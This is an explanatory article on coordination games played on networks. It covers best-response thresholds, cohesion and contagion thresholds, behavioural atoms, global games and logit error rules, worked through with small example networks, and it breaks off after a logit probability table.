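# Coordination among self-interested agents on networks: how local interaction produces group formation

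## Games on networks and what counts as a group

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In its textbook form, every player affects every other. In a game on a network, an agent's payoff (what it earns in money or points) depends only on its own choice and the choices of its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. Agents can be people, firms or computer programs, and an agent's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, give the choice of a language, a technology or a new product as typical cases. Influence still travels further than one link, because each neighbour also responds to its own neighbours. These local adjustments produce groups, sometimes a single one that includes the whole network and sometimes several that last side by side.

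### The coordination game

The simplest starting point has two players and two actions, A and B. They could be two messaging programs that cannot exchange messages with each other. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, work with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell goes to the agent choosing the row and the second to the other player:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
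|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination game: each player does better by matching the other, so both A-A and B-B are stable.

Agents play a copy of the game on every link of a network, but each agent must use the same action towards all its neighbours. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, treats this restriction as the source of the problem. If an agent could play A with one neighbour and B with the next, each link would settle independently and the shape of the network would make no difference. Under the restriction, an agent whose neighbours choose different actions must fail to coordinate with some of them.

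How many A-playing neighbours does it take to make A worthwhile? Let an agent have *d* neighbours, and let a share *p* of them play A. Playing A earns 3 from each of *pd* neighbours. Playing B earns 2 from each of the other (1 − *p*)*d*. So A is at least as good when

3*pd* ≥ 2(1 − *p*)*d*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2/5.

The degree cancels out, leaving 2/5 as the threshold *q*, the smallest share of neighbours that must play A before A is worth playing. With payoffs *a* for matching on A and *b* for matching on B, the same steps give *q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). Since neighbours come in whole numbers, an agent with three neighbours needs two playing A, because one third is too few. An agent with five also needs two, but then earns 6 from either choice, so the model needs a rule for ties.

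Many games also pay something, or cost something, when the players fail to match. Write *u*(A,B) for the payoff from playing A against a neighbour who plays B, and so on. Morris's general formula is then

*q* = [*u*(B,B) − *u*(A,B)] / ([*u*(B,B) − *u*(A,B)] + [*u*(A,A) − *u*(B,A)]).

The first bracket is the loss from playing A against a B-player, and the last is the loss from playing B against an A-player. The larger the first loss is relative to the other, the more of an agent's neighbors must play A before the agent will.

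An agent plays a best response when it picks the action with the highest payoff, given what its neighbours are doing now. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, show that best responses in this kind of game are identical to a threshold rule that the sociologist Mark Granovetter had proposed for riots, strikes and the spread of innovations. The equivalence holds even when every agent has a different *q*. A best response is short-sighted, since the agent does not consider how its neighbours will react, but Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, cite earlier experiments on ring-shaped networks in which 96 percent of decisions fitted it. It also requires little information. An agent that instead copies its most successful neighbour must know how well that neighbour is doing,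 which depends on that neighbour's own neighbours, as Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025) point out in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*.

The network is in a Nash equilibrium when every agent is playing a best response, so no agent gains by changing its choice alone. Everyone playing A is one equilibrium, and everyone playing B is another. Both actions can also coexist in equilibrium if the network contains groups cohesive enough to keep playing one action while their neighbors outside the group play the other.

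### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

With payoffs of 3 and 2, universal A has everything in its favour. The stag hunt is less comfortable. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
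| **Agent hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

The equilibrium in which both hunt stag is payoff dominant, meaning it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium. But if a hunter considers the other equally likely to hunt stag or hare, stag yields ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1.2) = −0.1 on average, while hare yields 0. Hare is risk dominant because it has the higher average payoff at these even odds. Equivalently, an action is risk dominant when its threshold is less than half of an agent's neighbours. Stag's threshold is 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent.

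The threshold determines when an agent switches, but not how well off it ends up. Take a matching game that pays 5 for agreeing on A, 6 for agreeing on B and 0 for a mismatch. The threshold for A is 6/11, the same as for stag in the stag hunt, so agents playing best responses would make the same moves in the same order in both games, from any starting point and on any network. Yet everyone choosing B is the best outcome in the matching game, while everyone hunting hare is the worse of the two equilibria in the stag hunt. So there is no general reason to expect local self-interest to lead to the outcome that everyone prefers. Other rules of behaviour can do better. According to *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, some models in which agents imitate successful neighbours favour the payoff-dominant outcome over the risk-dominant one.

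### Who moves when

Suppose two agents have only each other as neighbours, and one plays A while the other plays B. Both earn nothing. If they always revise at the same moment, each switches to the other's action, so they keep swapping forever and still earn nothing. If only one revises first, it matches its neighbour and neither switches again. With the 3-and-2 payoffs, they finish on A if the B-player moves first, and on B if the A-player does.

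The same thing happens on larger networks. In Morris's example, agents along a line alternate between the two actions, and all of them switch at every step. Jackson and Zenou note that even when every agent is linked to every other, two nearly equal groups can keep swapping actions if *q* is close to one half. Adam and colleagues proved that simultaneous best responses on any finite network end in either a fixed state or a cycle of two states, within a number of steps at most proportional to the square of the number of agents.

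One-at-a-time updating always reaches an equilibrium, as Xia and colleagues recount from earlier work. In the 3-and-2 game, the two ends of a link always earn the same amount. When a single agent switches to a better action, the sum of these amounts, counting each link once, rises by exactly that agent's gain, because nothing changes on any other link. A finite network has finitely many states, so the total cannot keep rising and the switching must stop, provided that indifferent agents don't switch. The same holds for games such as the stag hunt, where the two ends can earn different amounts, because one can replace their payoffs with a simpler table that has the same *q*. The argument fails for simultaneous moves because each agent calculates its gain against an action that its neighbour may be abandoning at the same moment.

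Anti-coordination games, in which an agent gains by differing from its neighbours, show the same contrast. Play settles when agents update one at a time. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves that when agents update simultaneously, play ends in an equilibrium or a two-step cycle, within a number of steps at most proportional to the number of links.

*Coordination on Networks* describes a version of best response in which each agent gets a chance to revise with some fixed probability at each step. If that probability is one half for each of the two mismatched neighbours, there is an even chance in any step that exactly one of them switches, which ends the cycle. Endless switching is therefore partly a result of having all agents revise at the same time. It still matters for experiments that run in rounds, where everyone chooses at once.

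### Three things called a group

Nine agents are arranged in three triangles. One link joins the left triangle to the middle one, and another joins a different member of the middle triangle to the right one. Everyone in the outer triangles plays A, and everyone in the middle plays B. With the 3-and-2 payoffs, nobody wants to switch. An agent does better with A only if more than 2/5 of its neighbours play A, and that share is 1/3 for a middle agent with an outside link and 2/3 for an outer agent with one.

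The number of groups in this example depends on how we define a group. If a group is all the agents who take the same action, there are two, with six agents playing A and three playing B. If a group is a cluster, meaning a set of agents who take the same action and are linked through one another, there are three, because every path between the left and right triangles passes through B-players. If a group is a set of agents who chose one another as partners, there are none, because the agents here did not choose their links.

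The three counts can change independently. If the middle triangle switched to A, the number of behaviours would fall from two to one and the number of clusters from three to one. Before that change, a survey that recorded only the share of A-players would have missed that they formed two separate clusters. Players may even choose partners whose behaviour differs from their own. *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* describes an experiment in which players tried to bring a network to a single colour, and some could choose their own links. According to the title, they avoided partners who already agreed with them.

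Usage in the literature is looser. Morris calls any set of players a group, regardless of what they do or whether they are linked. In Broere and colleagues' experiment and elsewhere, a "clustered" network is one with densely linked neighbourhoods. The term describes the links before anyone has chosen an action.

### Three kinds of interest

Self-interested agents each act to raise their own payoff. The outcome depends on how the payoffs of different agents are related.

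*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) defines common interest as the case where all agents have identical reward functions, so everyone earns the same reward for the same collective result. Many colouring experiments with people fit this definition, because all players win a prize if the whole network reaches its goal and nobody does otherwise. Each agent's interest then matches the group's, and failures come from what agents cannot see or work out. Agents can still get stuck when none of them can improve its own surroundings with a single move.

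The 3-and-2 game is a common-interest game between two players, but not quite on a network. An agent on B with two neighbours on A and one on B earns 2. If it switches to A, it earns 6, but its neighbour on B loses 2. All the agents agree that universal A would be best, but each earns payoffs only from its own links, so one agent's best response can lower another's payoff.

In a mixed-interest game, everyone wants to agree but players differ over what to agree on. Broere and colleagues had 240 people play such a game in networks of 20. Half the players in each network earned 10 points for each neighbour they matched on blue and 8 for each they matched on yellow; for the other half the numbers were reversed. A mismatch earned nothing, and each person had to use the same colour with all neighbours. The derivation of *q* still applies, but there are now two thresholds. A player who prefers blue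 should choose it once 8/18 of their neighbours do (about 44 percent), while a player who prefers yellow should switch to blue only once 10/18 do (about 56 percent). With three, five or seven neighbours, no possible share falls between those two figures, so a self-interested player follows the local majority even when they prefer the other colour. Preference matters only at an exact tie, which requires an even number of neighbours. In the experiment, people with an even number of neighbours did choose their preferred colour more often when the data from all three networks were pooled, though the effect was not reliable in each network separately. In the network with dense neighbourhoods, most sessions ended with about half the players on each colour.

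In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not contributing, whatever the others do, but if none contributes, all are worse off than if everyone had. *The Cooperation Databank*, a collection of experiments on human cooperation, counts contributions to public goods and the sharing of common resources among the standard cases. The two-player form is the prisoner's dilemma. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 1.5 while the cooperator loses 0.5. Defecting therefore earns 0.5 more against either kind of opponent. An agent with four neighbours gains 2 by defecting, whatever they do, but if every agent does the same, each earns 0 instead of 4. Xia and colleagues show that the best response is always the same action, so there is no threshold number of cooperating neighbours at which an agent would switch. Cooperation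 can be the better choice when the same players meet repeatedly and look ahead, but agents who choose a short-sighted best response consider only the current round.

Larger groups face the dilemma when their members contribute to a common pot. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* uses the usual design, in which the experimenter multiplies all contributions by some factor and divides the result equally among the members. With four people and a factor of 2, each coin contributed produces two coins for the group and returns half a coin to the giver.

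Agents can be tempted to free ride without facing a social dilemma. In what Jackson and Zenou call a best-shot game, one provider serves all its neighbours, as when someone buys a book and lends it out. Each agent would rather have a neighbour buy the book, but an agent whose neighbours haven't bought it does best to buy it. On a star of four agents, it is an equilibrium for only the centre to buy the book, and another for all three outer agents to buy copies. Some agents therefore contribute out of self-interest, unlike in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

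Dafoe and colleagues classify both mixed interest and social dilemmas as "mixed motives", as does much of the AI literature. The difference is too large to ignore when studying group formation. People who agree on a colour for a shared prize have shown that they can coordinate, but nobody has tested whether they would give something up for the others.

### Action, links and position

So far, agents have changed only their actions, on a fixed network. Agents may also be able to change their links by dropping one partner and taking up another. The colour experiment in *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* separated the effect of choosing links from the effect of links merely changing, by comparing links that players chose, links that changed at random and links that stayed fixed. Each player could also earn an extra 50 cents if the network settled on that player's own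 colour, so players could use their choice of links to pursue interests that were partly shared and partly opposed.

An agent may also move to another position in the network, where it gets whatever neighbours that position has. Unlike an agent that chooses its links, a mover cannot keep one old neighbour and drop another, and its departure changes the surroundings of everyone it leaves. Clusters can form this way even if no agent changes its action or type. Broere and colleagues mention an experiment in which subjects could move, and they reached overall agreement much more easily once they could see how many people in total had made each choice.

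## When a local group can keep its own behaviour

Suppose a network has two groups of four agents. Every agent is linked to everyone else in its group, and one further link joins a member of the left group to a member of the right. These two members, the connectors, have four neighbours each, and the other six agents have three. The left group has adopted a new behaviour, A, while the right group still plays B. Whether A spreads across the link between the groups depends on *q*, the threshold for playing A.

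The right connector is the only agent on its side with a neighbour who plays A, and that is one neighbour out of four. If indifferent agents choose A, the connector switches to A when *q* is 1/4 or less. Each of the other three members on the right then has one A-player among three neighbours. Since 1/3 is greater than *q*, they switch in the next round, and the whole group plays A after two rounds.

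If *q* is above 1/4, the right connector stays on B, and the rest of its group never has a neighbour who plays A. For both groups to keep their behaviour, *q* must also be at most 3/4, because the left connector has three A-players among its four neighbours. If *q* is higher, the left connector switches to B. The other three agents in its group then have two A-players among their three neighbours, and they switch a round later.

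So both groups keep their behaviour when *q* is above 1/4 and at most 3/4. The 3-and-2 game has a threshold of 2/5, which is inside that range. The right group keeps earning 2 per link even though it could earn 3, because no member can do better by switching alone.

### Cohesion

Morris defines the cohesion of a group as the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. The smallest share matters because a group starts to lose its behaviour at the member with the largest share of neighbours outside. A group is *p*-cohesive if every member has at least a share *p* of its neighbours inside. Each group of four has a cohesion of 3/4, because its connector has three of its four neighbours inside, although the other members have all of theirs inside. A stretch of a thousand agents along a line has a cohesion of only 1/2, because the agent at each end has only one of its two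 neighbours inside.

A group playing B keeps playing it if the group's cohesion is greater than 1 − *q*. Less than a fraction *q* of each member's neighbours are then outside the group, so no member has a reason to switch first, even if all the outsiders play A. For the right-hand group the condition is 3/4 > 1 − *q*, which is again *q* > 1/4.

On a finite network, only a cohesive group can stop A from spreading. *Control and spread of contagion in networks with global effects* (Higgins and Sabarwal, 2023) gives the finite version of Morris's result. If the starting agents keep playing A, it spreads from them to everyone exactly when no group among the remaining agents has a cohesion above 1 − *q*. If A stops before reaching everyone, each remaining B-player has less than a share *q* of its neighbours on A, and so more than 1 − *q* on B. The remaining B-players therefore form a group with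 a cohesion above 1 − *q*.

Searching for such a group directly is impractical on all but very small networks, since 100 remaining agents can form about 10³⁰ groups. Higgins and Sabarwal instead let the agents play best responses until no one switches, lower *q* until A can spread further, and repeat. This requires checking at most one group per remaining agent. Starting from the left group of four, *q* has to be lowered once, to 1/4, where the right connector joins and everyone else follows.

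### How far a behaviour can spread

On a finite network, whether A can reach everyone depends on where it starts. Morris avoids this by assuming an infinite population, in which each agent has a limited number of neighbours, and asking whether A can reach everyone from some finite set of starters. The contagion threshold is the largest *q* at which it can. This threshold depends only on the network, not on the payoffs that determine *q*.

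| Network | Neighbours per agent | Contagion threshold | Can A spread at *q* = 2/5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Square grid, four nearest neighbours | 4 | 1/4 | No |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 | No |
| Square grid, everyone up to two steps away in each direction | 24 | 5/12 | Yes |
| Row of regions, *m* people in each | *m* + 1 | 1/(*m* + 1) | Only if *m* = 1 |

On the line, two adjacent A-players are enough to spread A whenever *q* is at most 1/2. The agent next to them has one of its two neighbours on A, so it switches, and then the agent after it does too.

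On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, a B-player just beyond the flat side of a large block of A-players has one neighbour in the block, one directly behind and two alongside, so A advances only if *q* is at most 1/4. Adding diagonal links puts three neighbours in the block, three behind and two alongside, which raises the limit to 3/8. With 24 neighbours, the counts are ten, ten and four, and the limit is 5/12. As the neighbourhood grows, the agents alongside make up a smaller share of it and the contagion threshold approaches 1/2. A behaviour with *q* = 2/5 therefore spreads when people deal with their 24 nearest neighbours but not when they deal with only the nearest eight.

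Choosing a different shape for the starting set doesn't help. For any finite set of starters, there is a half of the grid, with a straight edge, that contains none of them. On the four-neighbour grid, agents along that edge have three of their four neighbours inside the half, and the other agents in the half have all four. The half is therefore 3/4-cohesive and keeps its own behaviour whenever *q* is above 1/4.

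The last row of the table describes fully linked regions arranged in a line. Each person has links to the *m* − 1 others in their region and to one person in each of the two adjoining regions. Even when a whole region plays A, each person in the next region has only one A-player among their *m* + 1 neighbours. That share falls as regions get larger, from 1/4 in regions of three to 1/10 in regions of nine.

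No network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. The proof relies on counting mixed links, which join an A-player to a B-player. Suppose *q* is above 1/2 and agents switch one at a time. An agent that switches to A has more neighbours on A than on B. Its links to A-players stop being mixed and its links to B-players become mixed, so the number of mixed links falls by at least one. If ten agents with four neighbours each start on A, there are at most 40 mixed links at first, so at most 40 other agents can join them. Ties aside, only a risk-dominant action can therefore spread from a small group to an infinite population by best responses alone.

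How close a network's contagion threshold comes to this ceiling depends partly on how fast the number of agents within *n* steps of an agent grows as *n* increases. In a hierarchy where each agent has *m* subordinates, this growth is exponential, and the threshold is only 1/(*m* + 1). Morris explains that a behaviour which spreads fast at first must reach agents who have little to do with one another, and they cannot give the next agents enough support. He proves that the threshold is close to 1/2 if the growth is slower than exponential and agents far from the starters all have roughly the same share of their neighbours on the starters' side.

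A few long-range links need not lower the contagion threshold much. Morris places agents on a line, links each to the *r* nearest on either side, and adds a hierarchy in which each agent has *m* subordinates. The number of agents reachable from any one agent then grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the contagion threshold is still at least *r*/(2*r* + *m* + 1). With 50 neighbours on each side and two subordinates, this bound is 50/103, or about 0.49.

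The results change more if the starters are scattered. Suppose each agent independently begins on A with some small probability. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi which suggests that the threshold on the four-neighbour grid then rises from 1/4 to 1/2. For the regions, the threshold stays at 1/(*m* + 1). On the grid, only infinitely large groups are more than 1/2-cohesive, because every finite group has a corner, and any infinite group will contain some of the scattered starters. Two adjoining regions, however, form a finite group that is *m*/(*m* + 1)-cohesive, and in an infinite population some of these pairs will by chance contain no starters. Small, tight groups therefore block the spread of A more dependably than a long frontier does. The order in which agents revise does not affect any of these thresholds, as long as everyone gets further chances to revise.

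### Two conventions side by side

Morris proves that A and B can coexist in equilibrium exactly when the network contains two groups with no members in common, one *q*-cohesive and the other (1 − *q*)-cohesive. The first group can keep playing A, and the second can keep playing B.

Some agents may belong to neither group. Suppose the first group plays A and everyone else starts on B, and the unattached agents switch to A whenever that is a best response. Each switch gives the remaining unattached agents more reason to follow and never gives an A-player a reason to leave. When the switching stops, everyone is playing a best response. In the groups of four, the left group can keep playing A if *q* is at most 3/4, and the right group can keep playing B if 1 − *q* is at most 3/4. At exactly *q* = 1/4 the right connector is indifferent, so the split lasts only if indifferent agents choose B.

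The contagion threshold, which Morris writes as ξ, also gives a quicker way to identify when both actions can coexist. If the number of agents within *n* steps grows more slowly than exponentially, they can coexist at every *q* from ξ to 1 − ξ. This range is narrower when ξ is higher, so networks through which a new behaviour spreads easily are less able to sustain both actions. The range is 1/4 to 3/4 on the four-neighbour grid and 3/8 to 5/8 when diagonal neighbours are included, but on the line it contains only 1/2.

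A complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, cannot sustain groups with different behaviours. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2018), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, recount the theorem that the only equilibria on such a network are those in which everyone plays the same action. Suppose the population were split between A and B. Each A-player would have one fewer A-playing neighbour than each B-player, because a player is not its own neighbour. If an A-player had enough A-playing neighbours to stay with A, every B-player would have enough to switch to A.

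Cohesion can keep a better behaviour out of one group and preserve it in another. In the stag hunt, hunting stag has a threshold above 1/2, so it cannot spread from a small start through a large population. But a group of four with one outside link can keep hunting stag while everyone around it hunts hare. Tomassini and Pestelacci simulated coordination games with about a thousand agents on several kinds of network, including a co-authorship network from one branch of computer science. They conclude that densely linked neighbourhoods, and especially communities, help populations reach the more efficient outcome, and that local interaction may also explain polarisation.

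The argument so far shows when a difference can last, but not whether one will arise, since everyone playing A and everyone playing B remain equilibria on every network. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) studies agents on a large network who can communicate and coordinate only locally. Different regions then converge to different actions, even though the game is one of pure coordination, so the population cannot coordinate perfectly.

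### Atoms: agents who always act alike

A network can have many equilibria, and the division between agents who choose A and agents who choose B may differ in each. Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, ask which agents choose the same behaviour as each other in every equilibrium.

They call the set of agents who play A in an equilibrium a "convention". The set must be *q*-cohesive, so that its members keep playing A, and *q*-closed, meaning that everyone outside it has less than a share *q* of their neighbours in it, so that nobody else joins. At *q* = 2/5, the two groups of four have four conventions: nobody, the left group, the right group and everybody. Three members of the left group do not form a convention. They are cohesive enough, since each has at least two of its three or four neighbours in the set, but the fourth member would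 join them because all or most of its neighbours are in the set.

An atom is a largest set of agents who act alike in every convention. Splitting the population into those inside and those outside one convention, then splitting each piece by the next convention, and so on through all of them, gives the atoms. At *q* = 2/5 the atoms are the two groups of four. At *q* = 1/5 the only conventions left contain nobody or everybody, so all eight agents form one atom, including six who have no link to the other group.

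An atom can consist entirely of agents who have no links to one another. Suppose two go-betweens join the eight agents. Each has one neighbour in the left group and one in the right. The go-betweens are not linked to each other, and they attach to different members, none of them connectors. At *q* = 2/5, a go-between plays A if at least one of its two neighbours does. Both go-betweens therefore play A if either group plays A, and both play B if neither does. They always behave alike because they are exposed to the same influences, but each group of four sometimes behaves differently from them, so the two go-betweens form their own atom. As Jackson and Storms point out, an atom need not be a convention by itself. In this example, the go-betweens cannot keep playing A if both groups play B.

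Standard community-detection algorithms look for sets with many links inside and few links out, and nothing in that criterion favours putting two unlinked agents in a community of their own. Most also return one division of the network for all purposes, whereas atoms change with *q*. Raising *q* does not always split atoms into smaller pieces, because it makes it harder for a group to keep A but easier to stop outsiders from joining.

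Jackson and Storms relate atoms to social categories using a stochastic block model, a random network in which the chance of a link between two people depends only on their blocks, such as ethnic groups. They prove that in a large enough network, each atom is almost certainly a block or a combination of blocks, and that for every block there is some *q* at which it is an atom by itself. The theorem requires that each block's members have a larger share of their friends in that block than outsiders do, and that the expected number of friends in each block grows faster than the logarithm of the population.

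In one of their examples, half the population is blue and half green. On average, 40 percent of a blue's friends are blue, compared with 30 percent of a green's. Both colours therefore have mostly green friends, but the condition still holds because blues have a larger share of blue friends than greens do. At *q* = 0.35, blues can play A alone, because 40 percent is enough to keep them playing it and 30 percent is too little to bring in the greens. At *q* = 0.65, greens can play A alone, because 70 percent of their friends are green, compared with only 60 percent of blues' friends.

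At *q* = 0.5, neither colour can be the only one to keep A. Blues alone would give it up, and greens alone would lead the blues to adopt it. The two colours are separate atoms when *q* is between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.7, and form a single atom otherwise. So to predict where a behaviour will stop spreading, one needs to know how much support people want before they adopt it, as well as who is friends with whom.

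An organiser can also use atoms to choose where to introduce a new behaviour. Suppose all eight agents in the two groups play B, *q* is 2/5, and the organiser can persuade a few of them to switch to A and keep playing it. Persuading one ordinary member on each side brings in nobody else, nor does persuading the two connectors. Persuading two ordinary members of the left group brings in the rest of that group, because the third ordinary member then sees two A-players among three neighbours and the connector sees two among four. Persuading one ordinary member on the right is then enough to bring in the rest of the right group. The right connector switches because half of its neighbours, that member and the left connector, play A, and the last two members follow. Jackson and Storms found that choosing starters by atoms produced significantly more adoption than choosing them at random or with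 the most popular community-detection algorithm.

### Shares and numbers

All of these thresholds are shares of an agent's neighbours, but some behaviours require a fixed number of them. A person who wants to learn a four-player card game needs three friends who play it, whether they have ten friends or a hundred.

If everyone in two towns has 90 percent of their friends at home, a person with ten friends has one in the other town, and a person with a hundred has ten. A behaviour that people adopt once a third of their friends have done so won't spread between the towns in either case. If adoption instead takes three friends, the behaviour will spread between the towns when people have a hundred friends but not when they have ten. In the block model, the number of friends each person has in every other block grows without limit as the population grows, but the shares stay the same. Any fixed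 number of friends is therefore eventually low enough for a behaviour to spread between blocks, while a required share *q* still keeps it from spreading if *q* is high enough.

This affects the usual distinction between simple contagion, where one contact is enough, and complex contagion, where people need several. Jackson and Storms argue that a behaviour is confined when its threshold is higher than the share of links that people have across the divide, and that needing several contacts is not much of an obstacle in itself. In their view, this may explain why experiments have disagreed about how far complex contagions spread. Some early experiments used networks in which people had few neighbours, so needing more than one contact was much the same as needing a substantial fraction of them.

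Researchers have to determine which kind of threshold applies to each behaviour. In an American high school, Jackson and Storms found that a threshold based on the share of a student's friends who smoked explained smoking better than one based on their number. That fits a habit that depends on what is normal among one's friends, but one behaviour in one school is too little evidence to generalise much.

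### When agents are unsure what a behaviour is worth

Morris's agents know their payoffs and can see what their neighbours are doing. Leister, Zenou and Zhou (2022), in *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion*, study agents who have to decide at the same moment whether to adopt something of uncertain value. Adopting pays

*v* + *θ* + *φ* × (number of neighbours who adopt),

and not adopting pays nothing. Here *v* is the agent's own value for the technology, *θ* is a value common to everyone, and *φ* is the benefit from each adopting neighbour. Each agent receives a private estimate of *θ* with a small error, and adopts if the estimate is above a cutoff. With *θ* known exactly, the game often has several equilibria. With small errors, agents must also guess what their neighbours have estimated, and as the errors shrink towards zero only one set of cutoffs survives. Economists call this approach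 a global game. A coordination set is a connected set of agents who end up with the same cutoff.

The two groups of four show how much difference this makes. Let *v* = 0 and *φ* = 1, and suppose for now that all eight agents share a cutoff *θ*\*. An agent whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so *θ*\* plus the number of neighbours it expects to adopt equals zero. The probabilities that two linked agents assign to each other's adopting add up to one, so each link adds 1 to the sum of the eight agents' expectations. The network has 13 links, six in each group and one between them, so adding up the eight conditions gives 8*θ*\* + 13 = 0, or *θ*\* = −1.625.

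An algorithm from Leister and colleagues can check whether the agents share a cutoff. When all agents have the same *v*, it first finds the set with the most internal links per member, because those agents support one another best and adopt at the lowest *θ*. One group of four has 6/4 = 1.5 links per member. The whole network has 13/8 = 1.625, more than any smaller set, so all eight agents form one coordination set.

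When *θ* = −1.6, an agent gains from adopting only if at least two of its neighbours adopt. If everyone knows *θ*, the left group can adopt while the right does not, because the right connector would have only one adopting neighbour. If everyone has a slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*, all eight adopt. At *θ* = −1.7, the split is still an equilibrium when everyone knows *θ*, but nobody adopts when estimates are slightly inaccurate. Although the link between the groups is too weak to spread A when agents respond to what they see, it leads both groups to make the same choice when each agent has to guess.

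Other networks divide into more than one coordination set. Suppose four agents are all linked to each other and each also has its own neighbour outside this core. The core has 1.5 links per member, and the whole network has 10/8 = 1.25. The algorithm selects the core first, and its members adopt once *θ* reaches −1.5. It then counts the links that the outer agents add, including those to the core. These four agents add four links, so they adopt at −1. In general, a network forms one coordination set exactly when no part of it has a higher average degree than the whole. Stars and all other trees meet this condition, even when some agents have many more links than others.

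A small change in one agent's *v* shifts the cutoff for every member of its coordination set and for no one else. If one core member's *v* rises by 0.04, the *θ* cutoff for all four core members falls by 0.01, while the outer agents' cutoffs stay the same. In the two groups of four, a rise of 0.08 in any single agent's *v* lowers the cutoff for all eight by 0.01.

An atom is a set of agents that no equilibrium can divide, whereas a coordination set describes behaviour in the one equilibrium that small errors select. Whether groups can behave differently also depends on the payoff rule. In Leister and colleagues' model, payoffs depend on the number of neighbours who adopt. When they use the share of neighbours instead and give all agents the same *v*, either everyone adopts or nobody does, on any network. In Jackson and Storms's model, by contrast, thresholds in shares allow blocks to keep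 separate conventions.

Which model fits depends on whether people can observe one another's choices and respond. Jackson and Storms argue that they usually can for long-term choices, such as a language or a technology, which gives them time to respond in ways that preserve an established habit. The global game suits a one-time decision under uncertainty, as when farmers must all choose a new crop before the season starts. Its prediction is somewhat fragile. Leister and colleagues acknowledge the standard objection that other small uncertainties, about what agents believe about one another's beliefs, can lead to a different equilibrium.

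### Loosening the assumptions

Real thresholds differ from person to person, and nobody knows them exactly, but the split between the two groups of four doesn't depend much on their exact values. It lasts as long as the left connector's threshold is at most 3/4 and the right connector's is above 1/4. The other six agents can have any thresholds between 0 and 1. An observer who sees the two groups behaving differently, and assumes a common *q*, can infer that *q* lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Jackson and Storms develop methods for estimating thresholds from observed behaviour in this way.

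On larger networks a small error can matter much more. Jackson and Storms mapped the atoms of an American high school from a national survey of adolescents, first for *q* equal to exactly 1/3 and then using only "robust" conventions, those that survive at thresholds slightly below and above 1/3. The second map had noticeably coarser atoms. People with three or six friends can easily have exactly a third of them on A, so a tiny change in *q* is enough to change what they do. A fine-grained map of atoms at a round number like 1/3 is therefore somewhat suspect, and divisions that survive across a range of thresholds are more reliable.

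The requirement to use one action with all neighbours matters more. Higgins and Sabarwal mention that Oyama and Takahashi extended Morris's model to a "bilingual" game, and the messaging programs with payoffs of 3 and 2 show how this can change the outcome. Suppose the left group uses A, the right group uses B, and anyone may install both at an extra cost. Two people who both have A use it. The right connector earns 6 with B alone and 9 minus the cost with both. At a cost of 2.5, the right connector installs both, and both conventions survive. Nobody else installs both, because another member of the right group would go from 6 to 7 − 2.5 = 4.5.

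At a cost of 0.5, the other members on the right now gain by installing both, since 7 − 0.5 is more than 6. Once all four have A, none of them needs B, and they drop it to save the cost. A takes over at *q* = 2/5, where it could not cross the link before. A low cost of compatibility can thus end a division that a moderate cost preserves.

Agents may also care about what the wider population does. Higgins and Sabarwal add a payoff that rises with total adoption, and simulate it on networks of 1,000 agents in which a few have very many links. In their networks with low and moderate connectivity, A reached everyone regardless of *q* once 40 percent of agents were committed to it. In most cases, the outcome went from no spread to complete spread when the starting set grew by only six or seven percentage points. Cohesion protects a group much less against a trend its members can see across the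 whole population than against the influence of its neighbours.

Finally, links change, sometimes because agents choose new partners. In two sets of networks recorded over time, Jackson and Storms found that links within atoms were significantly more likely to last than links between them. They suggest that people may gain more from friends whose behaviour matches their own. The data don't rule out a simpler explanation, that friendships within an atom last because the people in it are more alike or have more friends in common. Either way, losing outside links strengthens the division. If the two connectors lose touch, every agent's neighbours are all in its own group, so each group can keep its behaviour at any threshold.

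## How random errors move a population between conventions

Suppose again that two groups of four agents are each fully linked internally and joined by one link, with the left group playing A and the right group playing B. With the 3-and-2 payoffs, they stay divided forever if every agent always plays its best response. If agents sometimes choose the worse action, no pattern is permanent, because some sequence of errors leads from any state to any other. Theory can still predict how much time the population spends in each state and how long it takes to leave one. Tomassini and Pestelacci suggest that people may make such errors because they are experimenting or don't know the game well enough.

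### The log-linear rule

The simplest error rule gives every agent the same small chance of choosing wrongly, whatever the mistake costs. Under the log-linear rule, also known as logit, expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. An agent that revises its choice picks A with probability

*P*(A) = exp(*βU*(A)) / [exp(*βU*(A)) + exp(*βU*(B))],

where *U*(A) and *U*(B) are what the two actions would earn against the neighbours' current choices. The weight on each action rises exponentially with its payoff. At *β* = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as *β* grows the rule approaches a best response. An agent with four neighbours in the 3-and-2 game would behave as follows:

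| Neighbours on A | A earns | B earns | Chance of A at *β* = 0.5 | Chance of A at *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 97% | 99.9% |

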